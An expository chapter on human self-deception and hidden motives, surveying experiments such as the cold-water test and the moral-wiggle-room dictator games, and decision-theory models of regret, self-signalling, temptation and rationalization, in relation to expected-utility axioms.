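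People's explanations become less accurate with delay. Nisbett and Wilson expected them to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget what was in front of them and fill the gaps with theory. In an example involving opinions, George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) surveyed high-school students about bussing children to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with one another into small groups, each with a well-prepared confederate who argued the other side. Most of those who had favoured bussing came to oppose it. When asked for their original opinions, these students on average recalled having opposed bussing, even though the researchers had told them their answers would be checked against the original survey.

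Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked for reports straight after the last choice. Their figures may therefore be higher than we should expect for a decision someone made last year without expecting to explain it. Choices in daily life also seldom come as tables of attributes, and people may find an influence harder to notice when nobody has named it.

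None of these experiments compared people who were paid for accurate reports about themselves with people who were not, so we cannot tell from them how much payment would help. Observers who were paid were still less accurate than the people they were describing, presumably because they lacked some of the information. In the studies of homes and films, participants also had nothing to lose by telling the truth, since few people mind admitting, for example, that they care about the kitchen when choosing a home. Morris and colleagues caution that this may not hold for choices about other people, where someone may not want to know, or may not want to admit, that a social bias influenced her.

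## Do people deceive themselves about their motives, and why would they?

Some motives are embarrassing to admit. Suppose a woman gives £1,000 to a hospital mainly to see her name on a plaque, but says she gave it for the patients. She may be lying. She may lack access to the real cause, like the stocking shoppers, whose choices depended on the order of the stockings, which they never thought about. Or she may be deceiving herself, if wanting to be the sort of person who gives for the patients has led her to believe that she did.

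Someone who lies about her motive, someone who lacks access to it and someone who deceives herself about it would all say the same thing, but different things would change their answers. A liar may tell the truth if she is paid to and nobody else will hear. Payment does little for someone who lacks access to her motives, and she should be as likely to overlook a dull motive as a shameful one. A self-deceiver's mistakes should favour what she would like to believe, even when she answers in private, and they should grow when she has more to gain from the belief. Most of the experiments below look for this last pattern.

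### Does a self-deceiver know the truth?

Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to another person, where the liar knows the truth and intends the victim to believe something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that arise when one person is both liar and victim. The self-deceiver has to believe something and also believe its opposite, and she has to carry out a plan that seems bound to fail if she knows what she is doing.

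The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs and argued that the mind can keep those beliefs apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes the distinction he relied on. A man can believe that his wife is faithful and also believe that she is not, without believing that she both is and isn't. For Davidson, the unwelcome belief explains why the man avoids the evidence, because he would have no reason to avoid it unless he saw what it suggested. This account requires a boundary inside the mind, and critics complain that we have little reason to believe in one except that it would resolve the paradoxes.

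Other defenders of the traditional model argue that self-deception happens in stages over time. An official might destroy the records of her crimes and write false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the diary and believes it. She never holds the true and false beliefs at the same time, but everyday self-deception rarely involves this much preparation.

Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, rejects the comparison with lying altogether. In one of his examples, Sam has always trusted his wife, Sally. Lately she comes home late about two nights a week, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so these public outings suggest that she is innocent. He is wrong, but he never believed the truth and never planned to mislead himself. He only wanted Sally to be faithful, and this affected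 how he read the evidence. Mele proposes that a person deceives herself in acquiring a belief if four conditions hold:

1. The belief is false.
2. She treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what she wants or feels.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way, not through some freak accident.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

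He offers these as sufficient conditions, so there may be other kinds of self-deception.

We have good evidence that this sort of bias exists. Ziva Kunda (1987) had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, heavy consumers were, if anything, slightly more convinced than light consumers, so heavy caffeine use alone doesn't explain the women's scepticism. The gap among the women disappeared in another version of the study that described the danger as modest. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have looked harder for flaws in the frightening article, or read it less carefully, and they could have done either without secretly believing it.

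The evidence for contradictory beliefs is much weaker. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played people recordings of voices, and some denied that a voice was their own while their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise their own voice. Mele replies that the body may react before a person has formed any belief. Another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the participants may only have registered that the voice was familiar.

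Critics of Mele point to people who seem to know exactly what they are avoiding. In one example, a student named Ellen says that she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to talk. Mele answers that she need only suspect that she is failing, because a suspicion is enough to make her dread the results, and she can have one while still believing that she will pass.

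Another problem, raised by José Bermúdez, is that wanting something to be true often has no effect on what we believe. Mele's explanation is that people also respond to the consequences of being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its maker doesn't exploit farmers. He accepts this on thin evidence because, for him, giving up the chocolate needlessly would be the worse mistake. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, a false belief could damage his credibility, and he would check more carefully. The same idea may also explain why a jealous husband becomes convinced of an affair he doesn't want to be real, since to him the worst mistake would be to trust his wife and look a fool.

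Mele's account is easier to test. An experimenter can measure whether people's beliefs shift towards what suits them, but it is very hard to show that they also unconsciously hold the true belief.

### Why would self-deception evolve?

Comforting beliefs can harm the people who hold them. Overconfident traders lose money, and overconfident chief executives make bad acquisitions. If self-deception only made people feel better, it is unclear why natural selection would have preserved it.

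The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that we deceive ourselves in order to deceive others. A person who knows that she is lying may sweat, avoid eye contact or speak in a strained voice. If she believes what she says, she has no lie to give away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add two further benefits. Lying takes mental effort, because the liar has to keep track of both the truth and her story, and a self-deceiver is spared this work. People are also likely to punish her less if they find out, since she made an honest mistake. (The journal *Nature* retracted a paper on dancing and bodily symmetry that Trivers had co-written, after he himself argued that its data were fabricated. It did not concern self-deception.)

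Trivers took self-deception to involve contradictory beliefs, one of them unconscious. Mele points out that Trivers's theory works better without this assumption. If an unconscious belief can produce a skin response, it might also produce the signs of lying that self-deception is supposed to remove.

A more serious difficulty is that people are bad at spotting lies. In laboratory studies they do only slightly better than chance, so a liar seems to have little to fear. Defenders of the theory can reply that these studies mostly involve strangers with nothing at stake, whereas our ancestors had to deceive relatives and neighbours who knew them well. That is reasonable, but nobody can measure how often our ancestors caught each other lying. Researchers can, however, test whether people today deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade, and whether it helps them.

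### Do people believe more when they have to persuade?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both parts of the theory on 288 people in Munich. Everyone took a 15-question intelligence test in an anonymous group of four. Half, the contestants, then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half did not yet know this.

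Before the interviews, each participant privately stated the probability that she was in the top two. She did this by naming the chance of winning €3 in a lottery that she would value as much as a bet paying €3 if she was in the top two. Answering truthfully gave her the best chance of the prize, and the instructions stressed that no other participant would see her answer, so she had nothing to gain from a deliberate lie.

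Contestants put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the others at 57.8%. The gap only just reached statistical significance, and it no longer did so without one very pessimistic person in the comparison group. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%, which makes the effect more credible. (In a 2017 version of the paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele also mention a pilot with 32 people, whose gap of 11 points was not significant.)

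Half of all participants are in the top two, so well-calibrated answers would average 50%. By that standard, the comparison groups were overconfident too. The prospect of persuading someone accounts for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence in the main experiment and a little over half in the follow-up. People may be somewhat overconfident by default because they so often need to impress others, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

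To test whether confidence helps, the researchers had to vary it at random, so they showed each contestant a ball drawn from a virtual urn. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for everyone else. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but the colour was misleading a quarter of the time, so some people gained or lost confidence by chance.

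Each contestant then sat opposite four "employers" in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, the probability that she was in the top two. The employers earned money for judging correctly. When the ball raised a contestant's private belief by 10 points, the employers rated her about 3 points higher. Roughly half of this increase came from the number she stated and the rest from her manner.

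Together, the two results suggest a small benefit, since a 4-point rise in private confidence would raise an employer's estimate by little more than 1 point. In a third of the sessions, the employers first read a short guide to detecting lies, and confidence did not seem to help at all. But in those sessions the balls had mostly matched people's true performance, so the researchers could not separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

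Contestants might also have become more confident because they enjoyed looking forward to €15, or because they wanted to feel less guilty about exaggerating. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for these motives in the follow-up and found no evidence of them. The effect was stronger among people who thought confidence would help. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When these participants could gather information about their results, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. Their confidence again made them more persuasive, but von Hippel co-wrote the paper, so this is not a fully independent test of his theory.

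These experiments concern beliefs about ability. An employee might find it just as useful to believe that she works late for the good of the company rather than for promotion, but the theory's predictions about motives need separate evidence.

### Kurzban's divided mind

Trivers's theory explains why a person might be wrong about her motives, but the psychologist Robert Kurzban doubts that there is a single "self" to be right or wrong. In *Hypocrisy*, he argues that the brain, like the body, consists of specialised systems, some of which work against each other. One makes a person want cheeseburgers and another makes her want to be healthy. The systems that produce speech don't produce every action, so a person can sincerely condemn something and then do it. In his book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, Kurzban compares the part that speaks to a press secretary, who defends the government's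 decisions without having made them or even knowing the reasons for them. This resembles Gazzaniga's "interpreter", but Kurzban adds an evolutionary reason for the speaker's ignorance, which is that a press secretary can be more convincing if she doesn't know too much.

A divided mind makes inconsistent choices likely but not inevitable, so Kurzban goes too far when he concludes that a person's actions over time are "guaranteed not to be mutually consistent". A taste for cheeseburgers and a concern for health can each have a weight in one utility function, just as size and kitchens did when Clara chose a home. As long as the weights stay the same, her choices can satisfy every axiom. They become inconsistent if the balance depends on which mental system the situation activates, so that she would pay at noon to have dessert removed from the menu and pay at eight to have it put back.

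### Simler and Hanson on institutions

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson apply these ideas to institutions. They argue that institutions such as schools, hospitals and charities serve motives that the people in them don't admit, often even to themselves. They look for features of an institution that make little sense given its official purpose.

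The final year of a degree raises a graduate's pay much more than the earlier years do, although students presumably don't learn much more in it. Simler and Hanson infer that students are largely paying to show employers that they are clever, hard-working and willing to conform, rather than to learn useful skills. Similarly, donors rarely compare how much good different charities do, which is less surprising if they give to look generous rather than to help people.

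Simler and Hanson suggest that medicine is partly a way of showing that we care about one another. Their case relies on a large experiment in the 1970s and early 1980s, in which the RAND Corporation randomly assigned American families to insurance plans. Families with free care used considerably more of it, but on most measures they ended up no healthier on average.

These puzzles need explaining, but hidden motives are only one possible explanation. Patients in the RAND experiment may have cared only about their health and wrongly believed that more treatment would improve it. Donors may find charities hard to compare. An institution's function can also differ from the motives of the people in it. A student may sincerely want to learn medieval history at a university that survives because employers use degrees to rank applicants. She then reports her motive correctly, and Simler and Hanson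 have explained why the university survives but not why she went.

The theory also risks being too easy to confirm. Almost any institution falls short of its stated aims, and with enough imagination one can find an unflattering motive that fits the shortfall. Testing the theory requires cases in which a hidden motive would produce different behaviour from ignorance or incompetence, and these are easier to arrange in a laboratory.

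### Holding an arm in cold water

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) gave 38 students a reason to cheat on a medical test, although cheating could not benefit them. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about the psychological and medical side of athletics. Each student held a forearm in very cold water for as long as possible, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Between the two tests, the researchers told some students that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others that they tolerate it for less time.

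The students tended to keep an arm in the water for more or less time, depending on which they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart. Keeping an arm in water doesn't improve anyone's heart, and a faked result isn't evidence about it. Yet only nine students admitted that they had tried to change their result. About 60% of those who denied trying concluded that they had the healthier kind of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

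Quattrone and Tversky took this as evidence of self-deception in the traditional sense, with the deniers believing both that they had tried and that they had not. Mele thinks the deniers need not have believed that they had tried. The students wanted a good result and believed that a longer (or shorter) time in the water would be one, which is enough to explain what they did, whether or not they had any belief, conscious or unconscious, about what they were trying to do. Similarly, a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love can believe that she simply wants to be a lawyer, without knowing her real motive even unconsciously.

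Some of the denials may have been accurate. A student who expects to have a healthy heart, and has just heard that healthy people feel the cold less after exercise, may feel it less because expectations affect pain, and so change her result without trying. Other students may have lied because it is embarrassing to admit to a researcher that you faked a test. The difference between the deniers and those who admitted trying is also weak evidence. 20% of nine people is only about two, and anyone who knows she cheated has a reason not to trust her result.

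Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, asked people to track dots on a screen as fast as they could. They told some that speed was a sign of high intelligence, and others that it was a sign of low intelligence. People adjusted their speed in whichever direction suggested high intelligence when the feedback about it was vague, but not when it gave precise figures. This is hard to explain as a simple attempt to impress the experimenter, but it makes sense if people need some vagueness to convince themselves that they aren't cheating.

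### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied a motive that most people would rather not admit to. One participant, the "dictator", chose between two options that affected her own pay and a stranger's:

| | Dictator's pay | Stranger's pay, version 1 | Stranger's pay, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

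In the baseline, dictators knew that they were playing version 1, and 14 of 19 gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get $5. Another 32 dictators saw only their own pay. The two versions were equally likely, and these dictators could find out which one applied by clicking a button at no cost. Fourteen of them didn't click. Among the 16 who were in fact playing version 1, only six chose the fair option.

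This is a problem for the VNM axioms if the outcomes are just the two payments. A dictator who takes A without looking has an even chance of either $6 for herself and $1 for the stranger, or $6 for herself and $5 for the stranger. If she looks first, she can instead have an even chance of either $5 each, or $6 for herself and $5 for the stranger. Both lotteries contain the same half chance of $6 and $5, so by independence, anyone who prefers $5 each to $6 and $1 must prefer to look. If the two groups of dictators were alike, at least one person in six had the fair preference and still didn't look, although the groups were so small that this figure is very rough.

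The basic finding has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variants of the same design. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common as a result.

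The drop of 15.6 points in altruism has to come from people who would have been generous if someone had told them the facts. People who would take the $6 whatever they learned have no use for the information, but if only they stayed ignorant, altruism would not fall overall, because everyone else would look and then choose as generously as before. It is still misleading to compare those who look with those who don't, since those who look probably cared more about the stranger to begin with.

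Inattention is a better rival explanation. In the original design, a dictator who does nothing stays ignorant, so some may have skipped the button out of haste or indifference to the instructions. Zachary Grossman tested this in 2014 by changing what people had to click. Ignorance was most common when they had to click to find out, less common when they had to click either way, and least common when they had to click to avoid finding out. So inertia probably explains some of the ignorance in the original design, but it can't explain why some people chose ignorance when both options took the same effort. It is less clear why fewer people stayed ignorant when doing so took a click. Perhaps few people want to avoid the facts, or perhaps ignorance is a poor excuse for people who had to ask for it.

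Vu and colleagues favour the view that people use ignorance as an excuse for selfishness, which lets them keep a good opinion of themselves. If so, strong moral language should make people avoid information more, because it increases the threat to their self-image. Vu therefore suggests that campaigners use such language sparingly, but says that the idea still needs systematic testing.

Spiekermann and Weiss (2013), in *Objective and subjective compliance*, suggest that many people may follow the rule "don't take money if you know that it hurts someone". A person with this rule has nothing to feel guilty about as long as she doesn't know of any harm, so she looks for information only when it is likely to make the rule less demanding. This explanation doesn't require her to hold false beliefs or hide anything from herself.

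The philosopher Richard Holton would call such a person wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived if she would readily admit why she didn't look. The dictator who says "I had no idea it would cost him anything" is telling the truth, and has deceived herself only if she also believes that she would have wanted to know.

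## Can hidden motives make inconsistent-looking choices consistent?

Some of the dictators who never clicked the button would have shared fairly if someone had told them the facts. If the only outcomes are the two payments, this pair of choices violates independence. One explanation is that these people cared less about the stranger, and more about not feeling guilty, than their informed choices suggest. Hidden motives can make some apparent violations consistent, but only if the analyst changes the list of outcomes.

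### When a false report matters

The VNM axioms constrain people's preferences, not what they say about them, so a gap between someone's words and deeds doesn't violate the axioms. A man who says he would pay a lot to protect the environment but always buys the cheapest flight and heating may still be VNM-rational, because a utility function that counts only money fits his choices.

Correcting someone's report removes an inconsistency only if the report was part of the evidence for it. The traveller who overstated how much he liked Bangkok seemed inconsistent because the experimenter combined what he said with what he chose. The inconsistency disappears when the experimenter uses his true indifference point. The proof that no utility function fits both Allais choices doesn't use reports. If a participant says she took the sure sum out of caution but really wanted to seem sensible to the experimenter,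 the two inequalities implied by her choices still contradict each other.

Discovering a hidden motive helps only if it shows that we described the outcomes wrongly. Perhaps we wrote down only sums of money, when one of the outcomes she was considering was "nothing, and the experimenter thinks I'm a fool". Then "nothing" might have different utilities in the first and second choices, so the proof would no longer apply.

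### A guilty motive for not looking

In the dictator experiment, the dictator chooses between A, which pays her $6, and B, which pays her $5. If her interests conflict with the stranger's, the stranger gets $1 from A and $5 from B. If their interests align, the stranger gets $5 from A and $1 from B. The two cases are equally likely.

Erin values a dollar for the stranger half as much as a dollar for herself. Fay cares only about her own money, except that taking A when she knows it hurts him makes her feel as bad as losing $2 would.

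| | Erin | Fay |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, takes A knowingly | 6.5 | 4 |
| Conflict, takes B knowingly | 7.5 | 5 |
| Aligned, takes A knowingly | 8.5 | 6 |
| Aligned, takes B knowingly | 5.5 | 5 |
| Average if she looks, then picks the better option | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Average if she takes A without looking | 7.5 | 6 |

Erin checks whether their interests conflict, while Fay prefers not to know. Both women choose B if they learn of a conflict, so an observer who saw only that choice might think them equally generous. Fay's hidden motive explains both her fair choice and her avoidance of the facts.

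Changing how much Erin cares about the stranger would not make her behave like Fay. If she values his dollars at more than a quarter of her own, she chooses B in a conflict and gains by looking. If she values them at less than a quarter, she chooses A whatever she learns, so looking makes no difference. Someone who cares only about the payments can always ignore free information, so she never has a reason to avoid it.

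Real people may have both motives. On the same assumptions, anyone who would choose B when informed but prefers not to look must value a dollar for the stranger at less than 25 cents for herself, so guilt must be the rest of her reason for choosing B.

We can also test this explanation. If it is right, Fay should be willing to pay up to 50 cents to stay ignorant. If A paid her $8 instead of $6 in a conflict, she should choose A knowingly, because $8 minus $2 for guilt is more than $5. If she refused, we would have to revise our estimate of her guilt.

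However, the dictator's knowledge is now part of the outcome. "$6 for me and $1 for him" counts as one outcome if she knew about the conflict and another if she didn't. We also have to decide what counts as knowing. If she learns that a conflict is 90% likely, taking A might cost her nothing, the full $2 or something in between, and we can't tell which from the original game.

The new outcomes are also hard to put into lotteries. The theorem requires preferences over every lottery on the listed outcomes, including one with an even chance of "$6 for me and $1 for him, taken knowingly". But if a coin toss after her choice decides whether the stranger loses, then when she chose, she didn't know that he would lose. Maurice's holiday preferences raised the same difficulty, because he had to rank options that nobody could offer him.

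### Using regret to rescue the Allais choices

The same method works on the Allais paradox. Take a version with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, and suppose that a woman's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.5 for $5 million. Without further motives, the sure million is worth 1 to her. The risky alternative is worth

0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.04,

so she should take the risk. Now suppose that ending up with nothing after giving up a sure million costs her an extra 5 in regret. The risky option is then worth

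0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.99,

and she takes the sure million. In the second choice there is no sure million to give up. An 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11 and a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.15, so she takes the longer shot. She has made the two Allais choices while maximising expected utility.

With these utilities the regret has to exceed 4, so it must hurt more than four times as much as winning a million pleases her. That should affect her other choices. Offered a choice between a sure million and a gamble that pays $5 million or nothing, she would take the gamble only if its chance of success were above about 92%. Without regret, she would accept any chance above 67%. If she accepted an 80% chance, that would be good evidence against the regret explanation.

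The explanation also depends on exactly what she regrets. Suppose the experimenter draws one of the hundred numbered tickets in front of her, and she minds knowing that the other option would have won, whether or not it was a sure thing. Ticket 1 pays nothing under the 10% option and $1 million under the 11% option. Her regret in that case lowers the value of the 10% option to 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, which is less than 0.11, so she should choose the 11% chance. Expected utility theory already allows the resulting pair of choices. Regret can explain the inconsistent-looking pair only if she specifically minds giving up a certain million, or if she never finds out what the other option would have paid.

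*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) discusses redefining outcomes as a defence against both the Allais paradox and the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds. It reports that the philosopher Richard Bradley largely endorses this defence in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Regret is a familiar feeling, so the defence is not absurd, but its success depends on which distinctions between outcomes we allow.

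### What limits outcome redescription?

Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that it is "essentially confused" to think choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves, because their consistency depends on the person's objectives, values or norms.

In one of his examples, a guest at a dinner table takes nothing if there is one apple left in the basket, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there are two, she takes one. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, but both choices make sense once we know about her manners.

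Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the usual tests while allowing for manners. The analyst lists which options a norm forbids in each situation, then checks whether the person chose the best of what remained. In the guest's case, the norm forbids just one thing, taking the apple when it is the only one. A preference for apples over nothing then fits both choices.

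The list must be based on evidence other than the choices it is supposed to explain. If an analyst could declare that a norm forbade every option a person turned down, any behaviour would pass the test. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on the norms in their framework, though they say they are not recommending arbitrary ones. In the apple example, we have independent evidence because other people follow the rule and the guest could have told us about it beforehand.

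In Sen's other example, new information explains the change of choice without any norm. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he decides to stay at home. He has learned something about the house from the offer. Tea in an ordinary house might be worth 1 to him, staying at home 0 and tea in a house with cocaine −1. If he first thinks there is a 5% chance of cocaine, accepting is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Once he hears the offer, accepting is worth −1. His beliefs changed but his utilities did not, so he can still be VNM-rational.

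Regret in the Allais problem is a harder case. John Broome's rule, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), lets us treat "nothing" and "nothing, having given up a sure million" as different outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. People who think regret is reasonable will say that this preference is rational, while those who think it foolish to regret a good gamble that happened to lose will disagree and call the Allais choices inconsistent. Broome's rule thus prevents some arbitrary redescriptions, but it doesn't settle the question that Allais and Savage disagreed about.

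Philip Pettit's rule depends on whether the person wants to avoid regret. The rule seems more useful to an observer, who could try to measure that motive separately. The observer can use one set of choices to estimate how much weight she gives to regret, then use that weight to predict another set. If every pair of lotteries needs a new weight, redescribing the outcomes to include regret no longer explains her choices.

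### Self-signalling

Fay's guilt was just a number in her utility function, but economists have tried to explain where such numbers come from. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, for example, developed models of self-signalling, in which people judge their own character by their actions because they cannot observe or remember their motives well. A person may then choose an action partly for what it will lead her to believe about herself.

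A simple version for the dictator game has a woman who is unsure whether she is generous and would like to believe that she is. Certainty that she is generous would be worth $4 to her, and a 50% belief is worth $2. Suppose that she would give herself

- a 55% chance of being generous if she looked and did what a generous person would do;
- a 50% chance if she took A without looking;
- no chance if she took A knowing that it hurt the stranger.

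If she looks and finds a conflict, she chooses B, because $5 plus $2.20 worth of self-respect beats the $6 from A. But looking is worth $5.50 + $2.20 = $7.70 on average, while not looking is worth $6 + $2 = $8. So, like Fay, she chooses fairly when informed but prefers to stay uninformed.

Ignorance works as an excuse only if it seems innocent. If not looking lowered her belief in her own generosity to 30%, remaining ignorant would be worth only $7.20 to her, and she would look. This might explain why Zachary Grossman found that fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to click to avoid the facts.

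### Temptation with self-deception

In *Self-Deception and Choice* (Kopylov and Noor, 2009), the hidden motive is a desire that the person believes she should not satisfy. In the theory, she first decides which situations will be open to her, then picks one, and finally chooses something in it. Temptation affects the last stage directly, and it also affects the middle stage because she finds excuses for going where she will give in.

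A situation is a menu of things to choose from. Write u for how good she thinks each thing is and v for how tempting it is. When she plans ahead, a menu a is worth

U(a) = max over x in a of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in a of v(y).

She expects to choose whatever scores highest on u and v together, and she counts the effort of resisting the most tempting item as a cost. When the time comes to pick a menu, she instead maximises

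(1 + κ)U(a) + λ × (the highest v in a), where κ ≥ λ > 0.

The second term is the effect of self-deception, which makes menus with strong temptations look better than she would have thought in advance.

For example, suppose tea has u = 1 and v = 0, and wine has u = 0 and v = 3. A café serves only tea, and a pub serves both. In the morning she values the café at 1 and the pub at 3 − 3 = 0, because she knows she would drink the wine. With κ and λ both equal to 1, the evening scores are 2 for the café and 3 for the pub, so she goes to the pub, even though in the morning she would have paid to rule it out.

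Kopylov and Noor assume that she deceives herself about a menu only if this leads to more indulgence and she has a plausible excuse. Suppose a bar serves only soft drinks and strong drinks, while a party serves those and moderate drinks too. If the party is no more tempting, she can't talk herself into choosing the bar, because the excuse would be too transparent. In their basic theory, she can relax her standards ("you only live once") or overlook the temptation, but she can't overestimate her willpower. They admit that this last restriction conflicts with common sense, since "I can stop after one" is a familiar excuse.

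Her morning preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, even though she chooses against them in the evening. This is possible because the theory applies the axioms to sets of menus, not to drinks. A VNM-rational agent who cares only about what she drinks would never pay to have fewer options.

### Rationalising past choices

People can also adjust their motives after acting. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) uses an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. He drives to the game through a snowstorm, although he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free. The $100 is a sunk cost, money he can't get back, so it should not affect his decision.

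The theory is that Bob wants to avoid admitting that he should not have bought the ticket. He chooses both an action and a *rationale*, which is a utility function that he could plausibly claim as his own. His total utility is

(1 − γ) × (his real utility) + γ × (the rationale's utility for what he did − the most he could have got under that rationale).

The second part is never above zero, and it is zero if everything he did was the best choice according to the rationale. The weight γ measures how much he cares about justifying himself.

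Suppose the game is really worth $180 to Bob and driving through the snow costs him the equivalent of $200. If he stays home, he loses $100. He can't rationalize this loss, because he could have declined the ticket, so his total utility is −100. If he goes, his real utility is 180 − 200 − 100 = −120, but he can tell himself that he loves basketball enough for the game to be worth $300 or more. Under that rationale he did nothing wrong, so the second part is zero and his total utility is −120(1 − γ). He goes if γ is greater than 1/6.

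If the ticket had been free, Bob would have had no mistake to justify, so he would have stayed at home. He would also have stayed at home if he had received a free ticket and lost $100 to an unexpectedly high utility bill. His choice therefore depends on an option he turned down in the past, which is irrelevant to an agent who considers only what can still happen.

Under the theory, people cannot rationalise every choice. If Bob had instead paid $100 for a financial contract that would lose him another $20 if he used it in a snowstorm, he would let it expire, because no plausible rationale favours losing $120 over losing $100. Eyster and colleagues recommend allowing only rationales that some people would act on if they knew all the facts. Some fans would pay $100 and drive through snow for a game, but almost nobody would pay $100 to eat the ticket.

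Some evidence suggests that sunk costs affect people more when they are responsible for the original decision. In a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen (2021), sunk costs affected people's investments substantially more when they had made the initial investment themselves. Guenzel (2021) found that companies were less willing to sell a business that had unexpectedly become more expensive after they agreed to buy it, and that this effect was much weaker if the chief executive who led the purchase had left. We would expect these results if people were protecting a past decision. But executives may be protecting their reputation with others, and some studies find no effect of sunk costs.

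Self-signalling explains Guenzel's result less well. A manager who invests despite a high price might later take this as a sign that she had good information. But if the price rises only after she has committed, paying it is not evidence of what she knew.

Eyster and colleagues also prove that an observer who sees enough of the right choices could work out, up to the usual rescaling, both a person's real utility function and the set of rationales open to her. So a hidden motive may be measurable, provided that the person chooses as the theory assumes.

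### Is addiction an unusual preference?

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that hidden preferences explain much of what psychiatrists call illness. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) builds on the work of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a myth. Economists distinguish what a person wants from what she can do. Caplan argues that physical illness mainly reduces what a person can do, whereas most mental illnesses are extreme preferences that few people share. On this view, an alcoholic values drink more than his job or family, and his preferences can satisfy all the axioms.

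Caplan proposes the "gun-to-the-head test" to tell the two apart. If a threat would make someone stop drinking, they were able to stop all along. He notes that drug users buy less when prices rise, and that many heavy users will quit for a moderate payment.

Many alcoholics say that they want to stop drinking but can't. Caplan argues that this is a misreport, and that they say it because expressing regret spares them some blame and punishment. In a 2018 Econlib post, he compares their claim to the polite excuse "I can't come to your party", which usually means that the speaker would rather do something else.

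The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has disputed this since *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (Alexander, 2015). His main objection, in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (Alexander, 2020), is that many physical illnesses fail the test too. At gunpoint, a person with shingles would stop scratching and a person with a migraine would go to a loud party. By Caplan's standard, shingles would be a new preference for scratching. Caplan accepts that physical illness changes preferences, but says that it also reduces abilities. For example, he can lift less weight when he has flu. Alexander answers that this loss of ability is not what bothers people about having flu.

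Alexander proposes separating goals, which are preferences a person is glad to have, from urges, which are preferences she would rather not have. In his example, a man's wish to stay sober and look after his family has a strength of 100, and his urge to drink has a strength of 200. Medication lowers the urge to 180. His reasons for staying sober rise to 190 with the help of Alcoholics Anonymous, a therapist, a threat from his boss, a book on self-control and a $20,000 deposit that he forfeits if he drinks, so he stays sober. Then a friend dies and he stops going to meetings. His urge returns to 200 and his reasons for staying sober fall to 170, so he drinks again.

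This man responds to incentives, just as Caplan says addicts do, and he always does what he most wants at the time. He could satisfy every VNM axiom if we include his circumstances in the outcomes. The gun-to-the-head test can't show whether Caplan or Alexander is right about him, because both expect a large enough threat to work. They disagree about whether his regret is sincere and whether the urge should count in judging what is good for him, and the axioms don't cover either question.

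Testing whether the regret is sincere would require other evidence. If people profess regret to avoid blame, it should be rarer among those with nobody to impress. A drinker who secretly paid to make drinking harder for himself would be hard to explain on Caplan's view. Caplan allows that a conflict between present and future selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but not a committed addict who only wants people to leave him alone. Alexander, in a passage that Caplan quotes, agrees that an alcoholic who wants no help is "in some sense rational". So Caplan and Alexander disagree most about people who ask for help and keep drinking.

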